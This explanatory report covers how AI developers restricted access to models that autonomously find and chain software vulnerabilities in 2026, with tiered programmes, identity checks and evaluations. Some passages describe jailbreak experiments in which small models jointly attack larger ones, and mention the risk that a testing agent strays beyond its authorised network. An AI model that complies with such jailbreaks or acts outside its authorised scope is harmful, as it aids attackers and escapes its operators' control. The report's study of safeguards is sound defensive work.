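# Controls on AI that finds and chains software vulnerabilities: verification, agreements, audit and oversight

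## What autonomous vulnerability discovery is and how access to it came to be restricted

Autonomous vulnerability discovery is the use of AI models to find unknown flaws in software, and often to turn those flaws into working attacks, with little human help. Security teams want it so they can find and fix flaws before attackers use them, while criminals and hostile states want it so they can break in before the flaws are fixed. People in the field call the ability dual-use because both groups search for flaws in the same way. During 2026 leading AI developers began to withhold its strongest forms from the general public and set up access programmes, which give approved users cyber capabilities that other users don't get.

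### A break-in made of small flaws

A hypothetical dental clinic has a booking website. When a booking fails, the error page shows the name of a computer on the clinic's internal network. The site also lets patients add a photo by entering a web address, and it fetches whatever is at that address. Any other machine in the clinic can read the internal computer's files without a password.

Each of these is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. An outsider can combine them by copying the computer's name from the error page into the photo form. The website can then fetch the patient records, because it is one of the clinic's own machines and needs no password to connect. A reviewer who looked at the flaws one at a time could reasonably mark all three as minor, because the computer's name is useless to someone who can't reach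 the computer, fetching a photo is harmless, and the missing password hardly matters while only the clinic's own machines can connect.

An exploit is code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. The outsider used an exploit chain, which is a sequence of exploits in which each makes the next possible. The reviewer rated each flaw low on the reasonable assumption that other barriers would hold, but the other flaws removed them.

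Chains are tedious to look for. A system with 40 minor flaws has 59,280 possible sequences of three different flaws, and nearly all of them don't produce a working attack. An experienced person can dismiss most at a glance, but somebody still has to notice the one that works. This work suits an agent, an AI model that uses tools to plan and carry out many steps without approval of each one, because it can spend hours trying something, reading the error message and trying something else.

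If the clinic had hired the outsider, the same steps would have been a penetration test, which is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. The difference is the owner's permission, and the tester's prompts to an AI model need not show whether they have it.

Chains also turn up in some of the world's most closely examined software. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how its model GPT‑5.6‑Cyber found two unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The first let an attacker tamper with memory, but only inside a sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain such damage. The second let the attacker escape the sandbox. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings and reported them privately to Google before publishing, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. Google fixed the first flaw, which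 counted as high-severity even on its own.

### What models can do as of December 2026

The best public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the UK government. It tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of a small and weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges. In the first test of the hardest, Zero Energy, two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

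Earlier ranges had a weak path for the models to find. Zero Energy had none. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls it a "threat-modelled" network, meaning that its designers worked out the likely attacks beforehand and defended against them. The work took five months, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports. Constantin also gives the figures for each model:

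| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

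The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The results therefore don't show that a member of the public could use the ordinary product to break into a real company's network. But anyone designing an access programme does need to know what the model can do without its safeguards, because such a programme loosens them.

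The missing security team is probably the most important of these conditions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by a firm outside OpenAI, tests some of the same skills with smaller exercises. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of the simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in all of the exercises on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85%. It hardly improved at evading detection, the one skill that Zero Energy did not require, scoring 52% compared with the older model's 51%.

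Irregular's numbers also help explain why Zero Energy produced such an abrupt result. GPT-5.6 Sol was already good at single tasks, but it never completed the range. Suppose an attack needs ten steps and a model succeeds at each one 85% of the time. If it can't retry a failed step, it completes the attack in about one run in five. If the attack needs twenty steps, it completes about one run in twenty-five. Real agents can retry, so this is only a rough picture. A modest gain on single steps can therefore take a model from nearly always failing at a long attack to nearly always succeeding.

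OpenAI gives a model its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", if the model can either develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating in November, and the AI Security Institute said its results support the rating for both Astra models. Irregular was more guarded about GPT-6 Astra, concluding that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but that its successes did not extend to "fully hardened targets". The two evaluators may mean different things by a hardened network.

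For now, attackers mostly manage without the most capable models. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the falling cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. Restrictions on the most capable models do little to stop such attacks, because they are aimed at future attacks that use something like Astra.

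### From February to October 2026

OpenAI moved first, launching a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February together with GPT‑5.3‑Codex, then its most capable model for security work. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presents the scheme as a way to get strong tools to defenders first, since other companies would soon have similar models, some of them open-weight (free for anyone to download and run without the developer's supervision). Willison (2026) writes that users who sent in a photo of a government identity document met fewer refusals.

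Anthropic instead began with a model that it had not released. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Joins Forces With Amazon, Microsoft, Apple on Cyber Defense AI* (2026) describes as a preview for selected partners. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code. By early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a general release would need safeguards strong and precise enough to stop misuse, and that, as far as Anthropic knew, no developer had them. The company also expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. On that view, the restriction gave defenders a short head start. They might struggle to use it, because checking,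 reporting and repairing the flaws had become the slow part of the work.

OpenAI had meanwhile widened its own scheme. In mid-April it added tiers of access, each with its own permitted work and entry requirements, and offered users in the highest tiers GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version of its general model with fewer restrictions on security work. It released a successor in a limited preview on 7 May, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

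In June Anthropic split its next generation of models into Fable 5, for the public, and Mythos 5, for approved users. The same month, the US government ordered access to both suspended. By late August the company was widening defenders' access to Mythos 5 (ThaiCERT, *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, 2026) and had set aside $35 million in usage credits to help open-source developers repair their software.

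The programmes then took roughly their present shape. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched a security programme named Daybreak in May and added two tiers on 10 August: Daybreak Blue for general defensive work and Daybreak Red for specialised research and testing. OpenAI now calls its Trusted Access scheme Daybreak Access. In October Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals can apply only for Defense Access. The Glasswing partners move into Specialized Access, where Anthropic and the US government review every new applicant together.

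### From the request to the requester

A developer's simplest protection is to judge the request. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful instructions and adds classifiers, which are automated filters that flag or block requests and outputs judged risky. This works fairly well for a request to steal somebody's passwords, but badly for most security work. OpenAI's launch post in February gave the standard example. The request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a programmer about to repair the code or from a thief who has a copy of it, and a filter that sees only the request has to block both or allow both.

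In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model, and that access should expand according to "who is using these systems and how they're being used". Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) stated as a rule that access should scale with "trust, validation, and safeguards".

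In practice, the same request can be refused or answered depending on the account that sends it. In August OpenAI published an internal test of how often its models complete advanced requests, such as developing an exploit chain or getting round a login. GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Daybreak Blue. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which is open only to Daybreak Red users, completed 95.0%. The test mainly measures whether the models comply, not how skilled they are, and OpenAI designed it, but the gap is too wide to depend on the details of the design. OpenAI also has its Astra model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that it considers higher risk.

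Developers still judge the request as well as the user. Filters still apply to ordinary users, and approved users must follow the developers' usage policies. The filters have also improved. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through, so people who have never proved who they are can sometimes get around the restrictions on the ordinary version of a very capable model.

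Judging the requester also has a weakness, because confirming someone's identity doesn't confirm their purpose. A person with a genuine passport may lie about the work, lose control of the account or let an agent stray onto somebody else's network. OpenAI and Anthropic have also disagreed about who should decide who gets access. OpenAI said in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it wanted objective criteria that software could increasingly apply. Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners by how much damage an attack on their code would do, and estimated that for most of them an attack would affect more than 100 million people. The two approaches have since become more similar. Anthropic now takes applications from independent researchers, and OpenAI keeps its specialised models for people it has approved for the upper tier.

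Once a developer bases access on who the user is and what they intend to do, it needs several controls that a filter alone did not require. It must decide which capabilities stay open to everyone and which need approval. It must verify applicants' identities and separately check that the target's owner has agreed to the test and its scope, meaning the systems, methods and dates that the authorisation covers. The access agreement obliges the user to stay within these limits. Monitoring and record-keeping create an audit trail, a record of who did what, when and under which authorisation, so that others can check it later. Outside auditors examine the developer, which would otherwise be the only judge of its own decisions. Governments can make some of these controls compulsory, including for companies that would not adopt them voluntarily.

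## Deciding which capabilities to restrict

A developer setting up an access programme first decides which kinds of security work to leave open to everyone, which to allow only with approval, and which to refuse to everyone. Anthropic set out its choices in detail in July 2026, when Fable 5 returned after its suspension. It sorted security work into four classes and trained the model's classifiers to tell them apart.

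### Open, approved or refused

The least restricted uses are those with little chance of abuse, such as writing secure code, fixing known flaws, reading logs for signs of an attack and taking malware apart to see how it works. The most restricted are ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware development and attacks on the internet's backbone. Anthropic blocks these for all Fable 5 users because they help attackers far more than defenders. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the blocked techniques, such as evading antivirus software, but blocks them because they are common in real attacks and can do serious harm.

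The difficult cases are in between. Professional testers are paid to do penetration testing, write exploits and move from one compromised machine to the next, and criminals do the same things. Anthropic calls this class high-risk dual use. Because a filter can't detect whether the user has permission, Anthropic blocks the whole class on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to trusted users.

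The remaining class, low-risk dual use, is more defensive than offensive. It includes scans of systems that anyone can reach from the internet. Anthropic intends to allow many requests in this class but blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin. A wider margin blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Anthropic treats a search for vulnerabilities as low-risk if other widely available models or tools could find the flaw, and as high-risk if they couldn't. This makes sense as a policy, because withholding a search that anyone can run elsewhere mostly hurts defenders. But it is awkward to enforce, since neither the user nor the filter can determine how hard a flaw is to find until somebody has found it. The classification also changes over time, because a high-risk search becomes low-risk once rival models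 can do it.

### How the tiers compare

Some of this blocked work is allowed after approval. The table below compares Anthropic's three tiers, as of October 2026, with OpenAI's levels. Red teaming means imitating a real attacker to test an organisation's defences, and triage means sorting reported flaws by urgency.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | Reviewing code, patching known issues, sorting security alerts | Standard: threat modelling, secure code review, patching, general defensive work |
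| Approval for defensive work | Defense Access: security operations, incident response, malware analysis, writing rules that detect attacks, triage and validation of vulnerabilities | Daybreak Blue: vulnerability triage, secure code review, malware analysis, writing detection rules, incident response, checking that patches work |
| Approval for offensive testing | Red Team Access: authorised penetration tests, red teaming, development of exploits and offensive tools; up to 75 users | Daybreak Red: advanced authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research |
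| Further approval | Specialized Access: authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the highest-severity techniques; up to 25 users | GPT‑6 Cyber, a specialised model, for Daybreak Red organisations that OpenAI approves separately |
| Refused to everyone | Wiping data or wrecking devices on a large scale, overloading services to knock them offline, causing physical damage, extortion, interfering in elections, anything that the user openly says is meant to do harm | Cyber abuse, including dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond its limits |

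The two companies describe their defensive tiers in nearly the same words but restrict different things. Anthropic includes the same families of models in all three of its tiers and relaxes the safeguards on them to a different degree in each. A freelance bug hunter with Defense Access and a large company's red team can both use Claude Mythos, but the bug hunter has tighter filters.

OpenAI's restrictions also depend on the model. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT‑5.6 Sol and GPT‑6 Sol. It does so on GPT‑6 Astra only if the user's organisation also has Daybreak Red, and it changes nothing on GPT‑6.2 Astra. A Blue user who moves to the newest model therefore has the same safeguards as the general public. Blue users cannot access the specialised Cyber models. Withholding a model is a stronger barrier than filtering its use, because someone who tricks a filter gets the capable model behind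 it.

Even on the models it covers, Blue removes only some of the restrictions. OpenAI says that Blue removes the filters around GPT‑5.6 Sol, but the model has also learned in training to refuse some requests, such as attacking a live production system. This explains why Blue users got only 2.0% of advanced requests completed in OpenAI's August test. To change the trained refusals, OpenAI had to train a separate model, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber. One of OpenAI's sample prompts asked for a tool to get past the password prompts on a Mac and decrypt the Chrome browser's cookies. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber answered it, while GPT‑5.6 Sol refused both with the filters on and with Blue, and the older GPT‑5.5‑Cyber also refused.

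However, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber scored below the ordinary GPT‑5.6 Sol on an exercise in finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter reports. GPT‑5.6 Sol also did best on a hard exploit-writing exercise with a limited number of steps. So for that generation of models, the upper tier restricted access to a more willing model at least as much as to a more skilled one.

The bottom row of the table also changed during 2026. Before October, approval lifted only Anthropic's blocks on dual-use work. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* gave ransomware code and mass data theft as examples of what stayed blocked regardless of a user's status. The list for Fable 5 also consisted mostly of techniques, including hidden channels for controlling hacked machines. Red Team Access now allows "adversary emulation", and it is hard to imitate a serious attacker without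 some of those techniques. The October list consists mostly of results and purposes instead. For example, a team with Specialized Access may test whether an intruder could reach the controls of a power grid, but it may not damage the grid. The list isn't exhaustive, so Anthropic may still block techniques that aren't on it.

Once the developer knows who the user is, it makes more sense to refuse requests for harmful results, such as extortion, than to refuse techniques that testers need for their work. This is harder to apply in the moment, because a filter can detect ransomware code as the model writes it, but whether a test will end in damage depends on what the user does next.

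### Giving users the output without the model

A developer can also take a middle course between opening a model and closing it, by sharing some of its output without giving users direct access. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards harmful work, and that the risk is much lower if the user receives only a particular product of the model's work, such as a patch or a security alert.

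Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product for business customers, gives users no way to ask Mythos 5 to turn a finding into an exploit. After an administrator switches the product on, a user picks a body of code for Mythos 5 to search, but never writes a prompt to the model. Mythos 5 returns a list of findings, each with the type of flaw, its severity, the model's confidence, and a suggested fix. To work on a fix interactively, the user opens a separate coding tool, which runs on whatever models the customer already has. A person must approve every patch.

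Other companies can offer the same kind of access in two forms that Anthropic recognises. In a managed service, a security firm's staff use Claude on a customer's behalf, and the customer gets only finished work that the staff have reviewed. In a constrained product, the customer uses a defensive tool built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users to pass their access on to customers and refers companies that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme.

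Output-only access doesn't help penetration testers much, because their job is to try something, see what happens and decide what to try next. The output can also be dangerous. A list of unfixed flaws with severity ratings gives an attacker a good place to start, and Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build exploits from a vulnerability report or a published patch. A scanner that returns only findings does reduce risk, because it doesn't carry out the later steps of an attack, but it still has to be used only on code whose owner wants it scanned.

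Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) go further in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They propose building strong attacking agents, confining them to audited cyber ranges, and using their findings to train separate agents that can only defend. They expect ordinary access controls to fail once capable models are widely available, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, and restricted models may leak or be copied. The proposal would keep the most dangerous systems away from customers entirely, but its weak point is the defensive agent. An agent that can find a flaw and explain how to repair it has most of the information an attacker wants, so "defensive-only" would have to describe what the agent is permitted to return, as it does in Claude Security.

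Zhuo and colleagues also raise a problem with restricting only expert-level work. Attackers who want money can profit even if most of their attempts fail. If an agent costs $2 per target and succeeds against one target in a thousand, it pays for itself once a successful break-in brings in more than $2,000. None of those break-ins has to involve a flaw that only a top expert could find. Anthropic draws its line at flaws that other models can't find, which is aimed at rare and severe attacks on important software and does little about cheap attacks on thousands of neglected websites. Restricting the search for simple flaws wouldn't do much about those attacks either, since other tools can find the flaws, and it would take the restricted tools away from the websites' owners.

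### The differential-access framework

The 2026 programmes resemble differential access, a framework from June 2025, months before OpenAI launched its first scheme. The framework aims to shape who gets AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage. Unlike ordinary misuse prevention, it requires developers to consider who would benefit from a capability as well as who might abuse it.

The framework has three approaches, which run from open to closed:

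- Promote access: the developer releases the capability widely and encourages defenders to adopt it, perhaps with funding or early access. This suits low-risk capabilities, especially those that open-weight models already match.
- Manage access: the developer gives different users different levels of capability and watches how they use it. This suits medium-risk capabilities and some high-risk ones.
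- Deny by default: only a few carefully vetted defenders get the capability. This suits a system that would give a small criminal group the powers of a national intelligence agency.

The choice between them depends on what the model can do, what the developer wants to achieve, and which defenders could help achieve it. The framework rates what the model can do on a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs from level 0 (no skill) through apprentice and expert to level 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The highest score in any area counts, so a developer should treat a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another as a 5. Safeguards can lower the effective level, and other people's additions, such as better tools or extra training, can raise it.

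Developers then rate defenders on maturity, meaning how secure they are and how well they could use the capability, and on criticality, meaning how much else depends on them. Large software and cloud companies, which score high on both, come first, along with organisations that are critical but less mature, such as many energy companies. Independent security researchers come next because they are skilled and their work protects others, even though little depends on them directly.

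Project Glasswing closely fits the deny-by-default approach, since its partners are a small group whose code matters to very large numbers of people. The later tiers fit less well, because the framework gives the most capable access to the most critical and mature defenders, while Anthropic now ranks applicants mainly by the task they need to do. According to Anthropic, operating critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify for Specialized Access, and Defense Access suits most such operators. That seems right, because a power company's security team usually needs to find and repair flaws, and giving it exploit-writing tools it will never use only creates another account worth stealing.

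The framework also serves some defenders poorly. A small water utility may badly need help but be unable to protect a powerful account or employ anyone who could use it. Strict entry rules would shut it out without stopping attackers who have similar tools. Output-only products are probably the best answer, because they let the utility benefit from a strong model without having to guard access to it.

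### Whether to assess the model or the whole system

All of this depends on measuring what a model can do and how well its refusals hold up. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue that developers and governments often measure both badly. They ran one experiment on each.

The first tested refusals. Five copies of a small open-weight model worked together to jailbreak two larger models, GPT‑4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The small models shared a memory of what had worked and combined their best attempts over 15 rounds. Each target faced 225 attacks, which asked for instructions for explosives, a phishing email or help breaking into a computer. Another AI model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and a researcher read every response it counted as a success.

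| | GPT‑4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful according to the AI judge | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Usable harmful content on manual check | 45.8% | 0% |

Claude often refused in a neatly structured answer, and the judge mistakenly gave it credit for following the requested format. A buyer who rejected any model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both models and missed the large difference between them.

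The exact zero is not fully reliable, because one person made each decision once and kept no record of the individual decisions. When Riegler and colleagues had three automated graders apply a published scoring guide, the graders rated between 1.9% and 11.6% of Claude's responses as harmful, partly because the guide gives credit for partial help. All three still rated GPT‑4o as much worse. Both models are now old, and only two of the three tasks involved computers. The general lesson still holds, because one clear case in which a judge counted refusals as successes is enough to support it.

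The second experiment tested skill at finding vulnerabilities. The researchers wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws and gave it to the same small model inside a harness, which is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions. The harness searched the code for suspicious patterns and fed the program awkward inputs, many written by hand in advance, while a monitoring tool watched for memory errors. The whole pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop.

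The researchers then took away the pattern search, the handwritten inputs and a step that tidied up the model's labels. The model had to write its own inputs to crash the program, and it triggered none of the nine flaws. Some of its inputs were just placeholder text. It pointed to two of the nine faulty lines but named the type of flaw correctly for only one of them.

Riegler and colleagues infer that capability belongs to the whole system, and that an assessment therefore has to cover all of it. Their experiment strongly supports a narrower claim, that the model should not be credited with the nine out of nine result. It is weaker evidence that a good harness makes a weak model dangerous. The researchers had adjusted the harness over five versions against the same nine flaws, and an early version scored 100% by reading the answers in the program's comments. Conventional tools did nearly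 all the work, and another component had already found the one flaw credited to the model. The pipeline would probably have done about as well without a language model.

The study also used one small model throughout the second experiment, so its results don't show how much a better model would have added. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports strong evidence that a better model can add a lot. OpenAI compared two of its models in the same harness. GPT‑5.6 Sol wrote working exploits for 166 Linux vulnerabilities and GPT‑6 Cyber wrote them for 948, more than five times as many. The harness alone can't explain the difference, since both models used it.

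The harness matters for strong models as well. Liu and colleagues, cited by Riegler and colleagues, report that one model's success rate on 89 tasks ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the harness. Liu's group also used an open-weight model and an automated search for better harnesses to find ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser. This result supports the inference better than the planted-flaw experiment does, because the model was capable and the browser was real.

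So the inference holds as a rule about testing. A capability score means little without a description of the harness, and a developer's own score is a minimum, because a customer may build a better harness. Developers should still restrict models, because they can withhold a model but, as Riegler and colleagues accept, anyone can write a harness and share it. They also accept that uncertainty about what others will get out of a model is a good reason to restrict it. A developer should test each model in the best harness it can build or borrow, set the tier by that result, and test again when harnesses improve.

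### An illustrative rule for granting access

A simple calculation helps to show how these considerations fit together. Let p be the chance that an applicant will misuse access, B the defensive benefit if they don't, and H the harm from an attack if they do. Let u be the share of that harm that this access adds, beyond what the applicant could have done with tools available anyway. The developer should then grant access when

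(1 − p)B > p · u · H

The left side is the expected benefit and the right side is the expected added harm. Solving for p gives a cut-off of B / (B + uH), and the developer should approve applicants whose chance of misuse is below it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that B is $100,000 and H is $50 million. The cut-off is about 1% if access adds a fifth of the harm (u = 0.2), and about 9% if it adds a fiftieth (u = 0.02). The developer can therefore accept much more doubt about users when the model adds little to what they already have.

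Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks contains the same idea, and uses the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The model does the same thing in both cases, so the score differs only because u has changed.

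The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 depended partly on how much a jailbreak added to a model's capabilities, which nobody had an agreed way to measure. Riegler and colleagues recount that Anthropic understood the cause of the suspension to be a jailbreak that essentially asked a model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak.

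Under the same rule, a developer can give output-only access to people it would otherwise refuse. For a group of applicants with a 3% chance of misuse, full access with u = 0.2 has an expected benefit of $97,000 and an expected added harm of $300,000, so the developer would refuse them. If a scanner gives them only 60% of the benefit but cuts u to 0.01, the expected benefit falls to $58,200 and the expected added harm to $15,000, so the developer would grant them access to the scanner.

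The rule leaves out a lot, starting with accidents. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry a risk of misalignment (the model doing something its user didn't intend) as well as misuse. An honest tester's agent might leave the authorised network and damage somebody else's. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents a model trained to stay within the scope researchers set, which suggests that the company takes the problem seriously. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50 million accident costs $50,000 on average, which would cancel half of B in the example. There is no reason to multiply this cost by u, since the accident would not have happened without the access.

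It also treats every dollar alike, whoever gains or loses it. In a programme with 1,000 users, each with a 1% chance of misuse, and u = 0.2, the honest users would gain about $99 million and about ten misusers would add $100 million of harm, which is close to break-even. But the benefits would go largely to the approved companies and their customers, while the harm might fall on a hospital with no connection to the programme. An average also hides the worst cases. Most misuse might cost very little while one attack costs billions, and a developer could reasonably refuse that risk even when the average looks acceptable.

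If two companies have similar models, each can say that its own adds little because the other's is available. Both then calculate a small u and relax their restrictions, although a joint decision to hold back would have kept the capability scarce until open-weight models caught up.

Finally, the cut-offs of 1% and 9% are hard to apply precisely because nobody knows p. A developer can't observe an applicant's intentions and has few past cases of misuse from which to estimate a rate, so it has to rely on evidence about who the applicant is and what work they have done.

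## Verifying who is asking for access

Verification in an access programme means collecting evidence about applicants before letting them in. Programmes tend to mix up three questions: whether an applicant's identity is real, whether they are competent, and whether they are trustworthy. Competence and trustworthiness don't always go together, since a criminal may be an excellent hacker and an honest graduate may have no idea how to run a penetration test safely. Trustworthiness matters most, but the programmes of 2026 have much less evidence about it than about identity, which they establish well, or competence, which they establish fairly well.

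### The person and the organisation

Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona, a company that checks identities for other businesses. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and a phone with a camera in case Persona asks for a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept scans, screenshots, digital licences or employee badges. Someone who has only an image of a stolen passport can't photograph the document itself. Persona can also compare the selfie with the document's photo, though a good forgery might still get through.

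Persona stores the images, and Anthropic's staff can view them on Persona's platform, for instance when they review an appeal. One company therefore handles identity documents for both developers' applicants, and the collection would be useful to a hostile state because many of those applicants have jobs that involve breaking into computers.

OpenAI also considers "device health" and other signals, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan and secure their account before the identity check can begin. They can apply only for Daybreak Blue, and passing every check does not guarantee approval. If someone fails, OpenAI's support staff can't overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it. An error in the process led OpenAI to withdraw some individual researchers' access in August.

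Anthropic asks an organisation for its legal name, address and business registration number, and asks the person applying for identity documents. An owner or administrator of the organisation's account must submit the application, using an email address on the organisation's own domain if it has one. A customer that uses Claude through a cloud provider also runs a command in its cloud account to prove that it controls the account.

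OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a similar sequence. The organisation fills in a form, and Persona emails the contact named on it with a request to complete a "Know Your Business" check, which confirms that the business is real. OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself, and decides separately on Blue and Red. Any employee can start an application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it, which stops one person from enrolling a company without its knowledge.

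A shell company can pass a business check because it has a genuine name, address and registration number, and in many countries anyone can register a company in a few days. For offensive work, Anthropic therefore wants evidence of what the organisation has done.

### Evidence of professional standing

Defense Access requires only a description of the applicant's security work, on top of the identity check, the security controls and the terms. Anthropic aims to decide these applications in two days. Red Team Access has a target of two weeks and requires evidence that depends on the kind of applicant:

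| Applicant | Evidence for Red Team Access |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of a security programme; the team's name, lead and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and either certified testers, public work or a redacted internal test report |
| Established testing firm | Any one of: authority to assign CVE numbers, full membership of FIRST, a recent CVE credit, or an accreditation such as CREST, CHECK or FedRAMP 3PAO |
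| Smaller firm with none of those | All of: registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, two or more certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |
| Government red team | The same as an in-house team, without the proof of a security programme |

CVE is the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and a credit in it names whoever found the flaw. FIRST is an international association of incident response teams. CREST accredits testing firms, CHECK is the British government's scheme for firms that test its systems, and a FedRAMP 3PAO assesses cloud services for US federal agencies. An in-house team can prove its security programme with an ISO 27001 certificate or another outside audit, with the cybersecurity section of an annual report, or with a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. Operators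 of critical infrastructure can cite a security obligation in their sector, and must also show that they are listed in the sector's registry.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as a public register. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence must also match the applicant's. These are good rules. Faking a screenshot takes minutes, while getting a false entry into an accreditation body's register requires deceiving the body or breaking into it.

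The options for an established firm vary a lot in difficulty. Accreditation normally involves a review of how a firm works, while a CVE credit may show only that somebody there once found a flaw in an obscure program. CVE credits are also getting easier to earn, because AI models now find such flaws with little effort. A two-person firm with one recent credit qualifies for the shorter list of requirements, while an equally good firm without one must produce four kinds of evidence. Anthropic's reviewers can correct for this, since meeting the requirements on either list doesn't guarantee approval, but a designer copying the scheme should probably ask for something alongside the CVE credit.

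All of this is mainly evidence of competence. It helps prevent accidents, because a skilled tester is less likely to let an agent access someone else's network by mistake. It does less to prevent misuse, because in the rule for granting access, skill raises both the benefit B from an honest user and the harm H from a dishonest one.

Specialized Access requires proof that the applicant has authority to test critical systems. Applicants must also list what they can't do in the Red Team tier.

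### Judging trustworthiness

Most of the evidence of trustworthiness is indirect. Organisations in Anthropic's two upper tiers must attest that they background-check their staff, so Anthropic relies on the employer's judgement.

Anthropic also assesses the organisation's circumstances. It may turn down a company whose main business isn't defence, or one in a country where the authorities could force it to hand over access. An honest company could fail on the second ground. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capability on or repurpose it.

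OpenAI seems less wary of such users. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* quotes the company as saying that Daybreak's users, spread across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, include defence organisations and law enforcement agencies. Anthropic doesn't rule these customers out, but the difference between the two policies shows that deciding whom to trust is partly a judgement about which purposes are legitimate, which an identity document can't settle.

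### The named users

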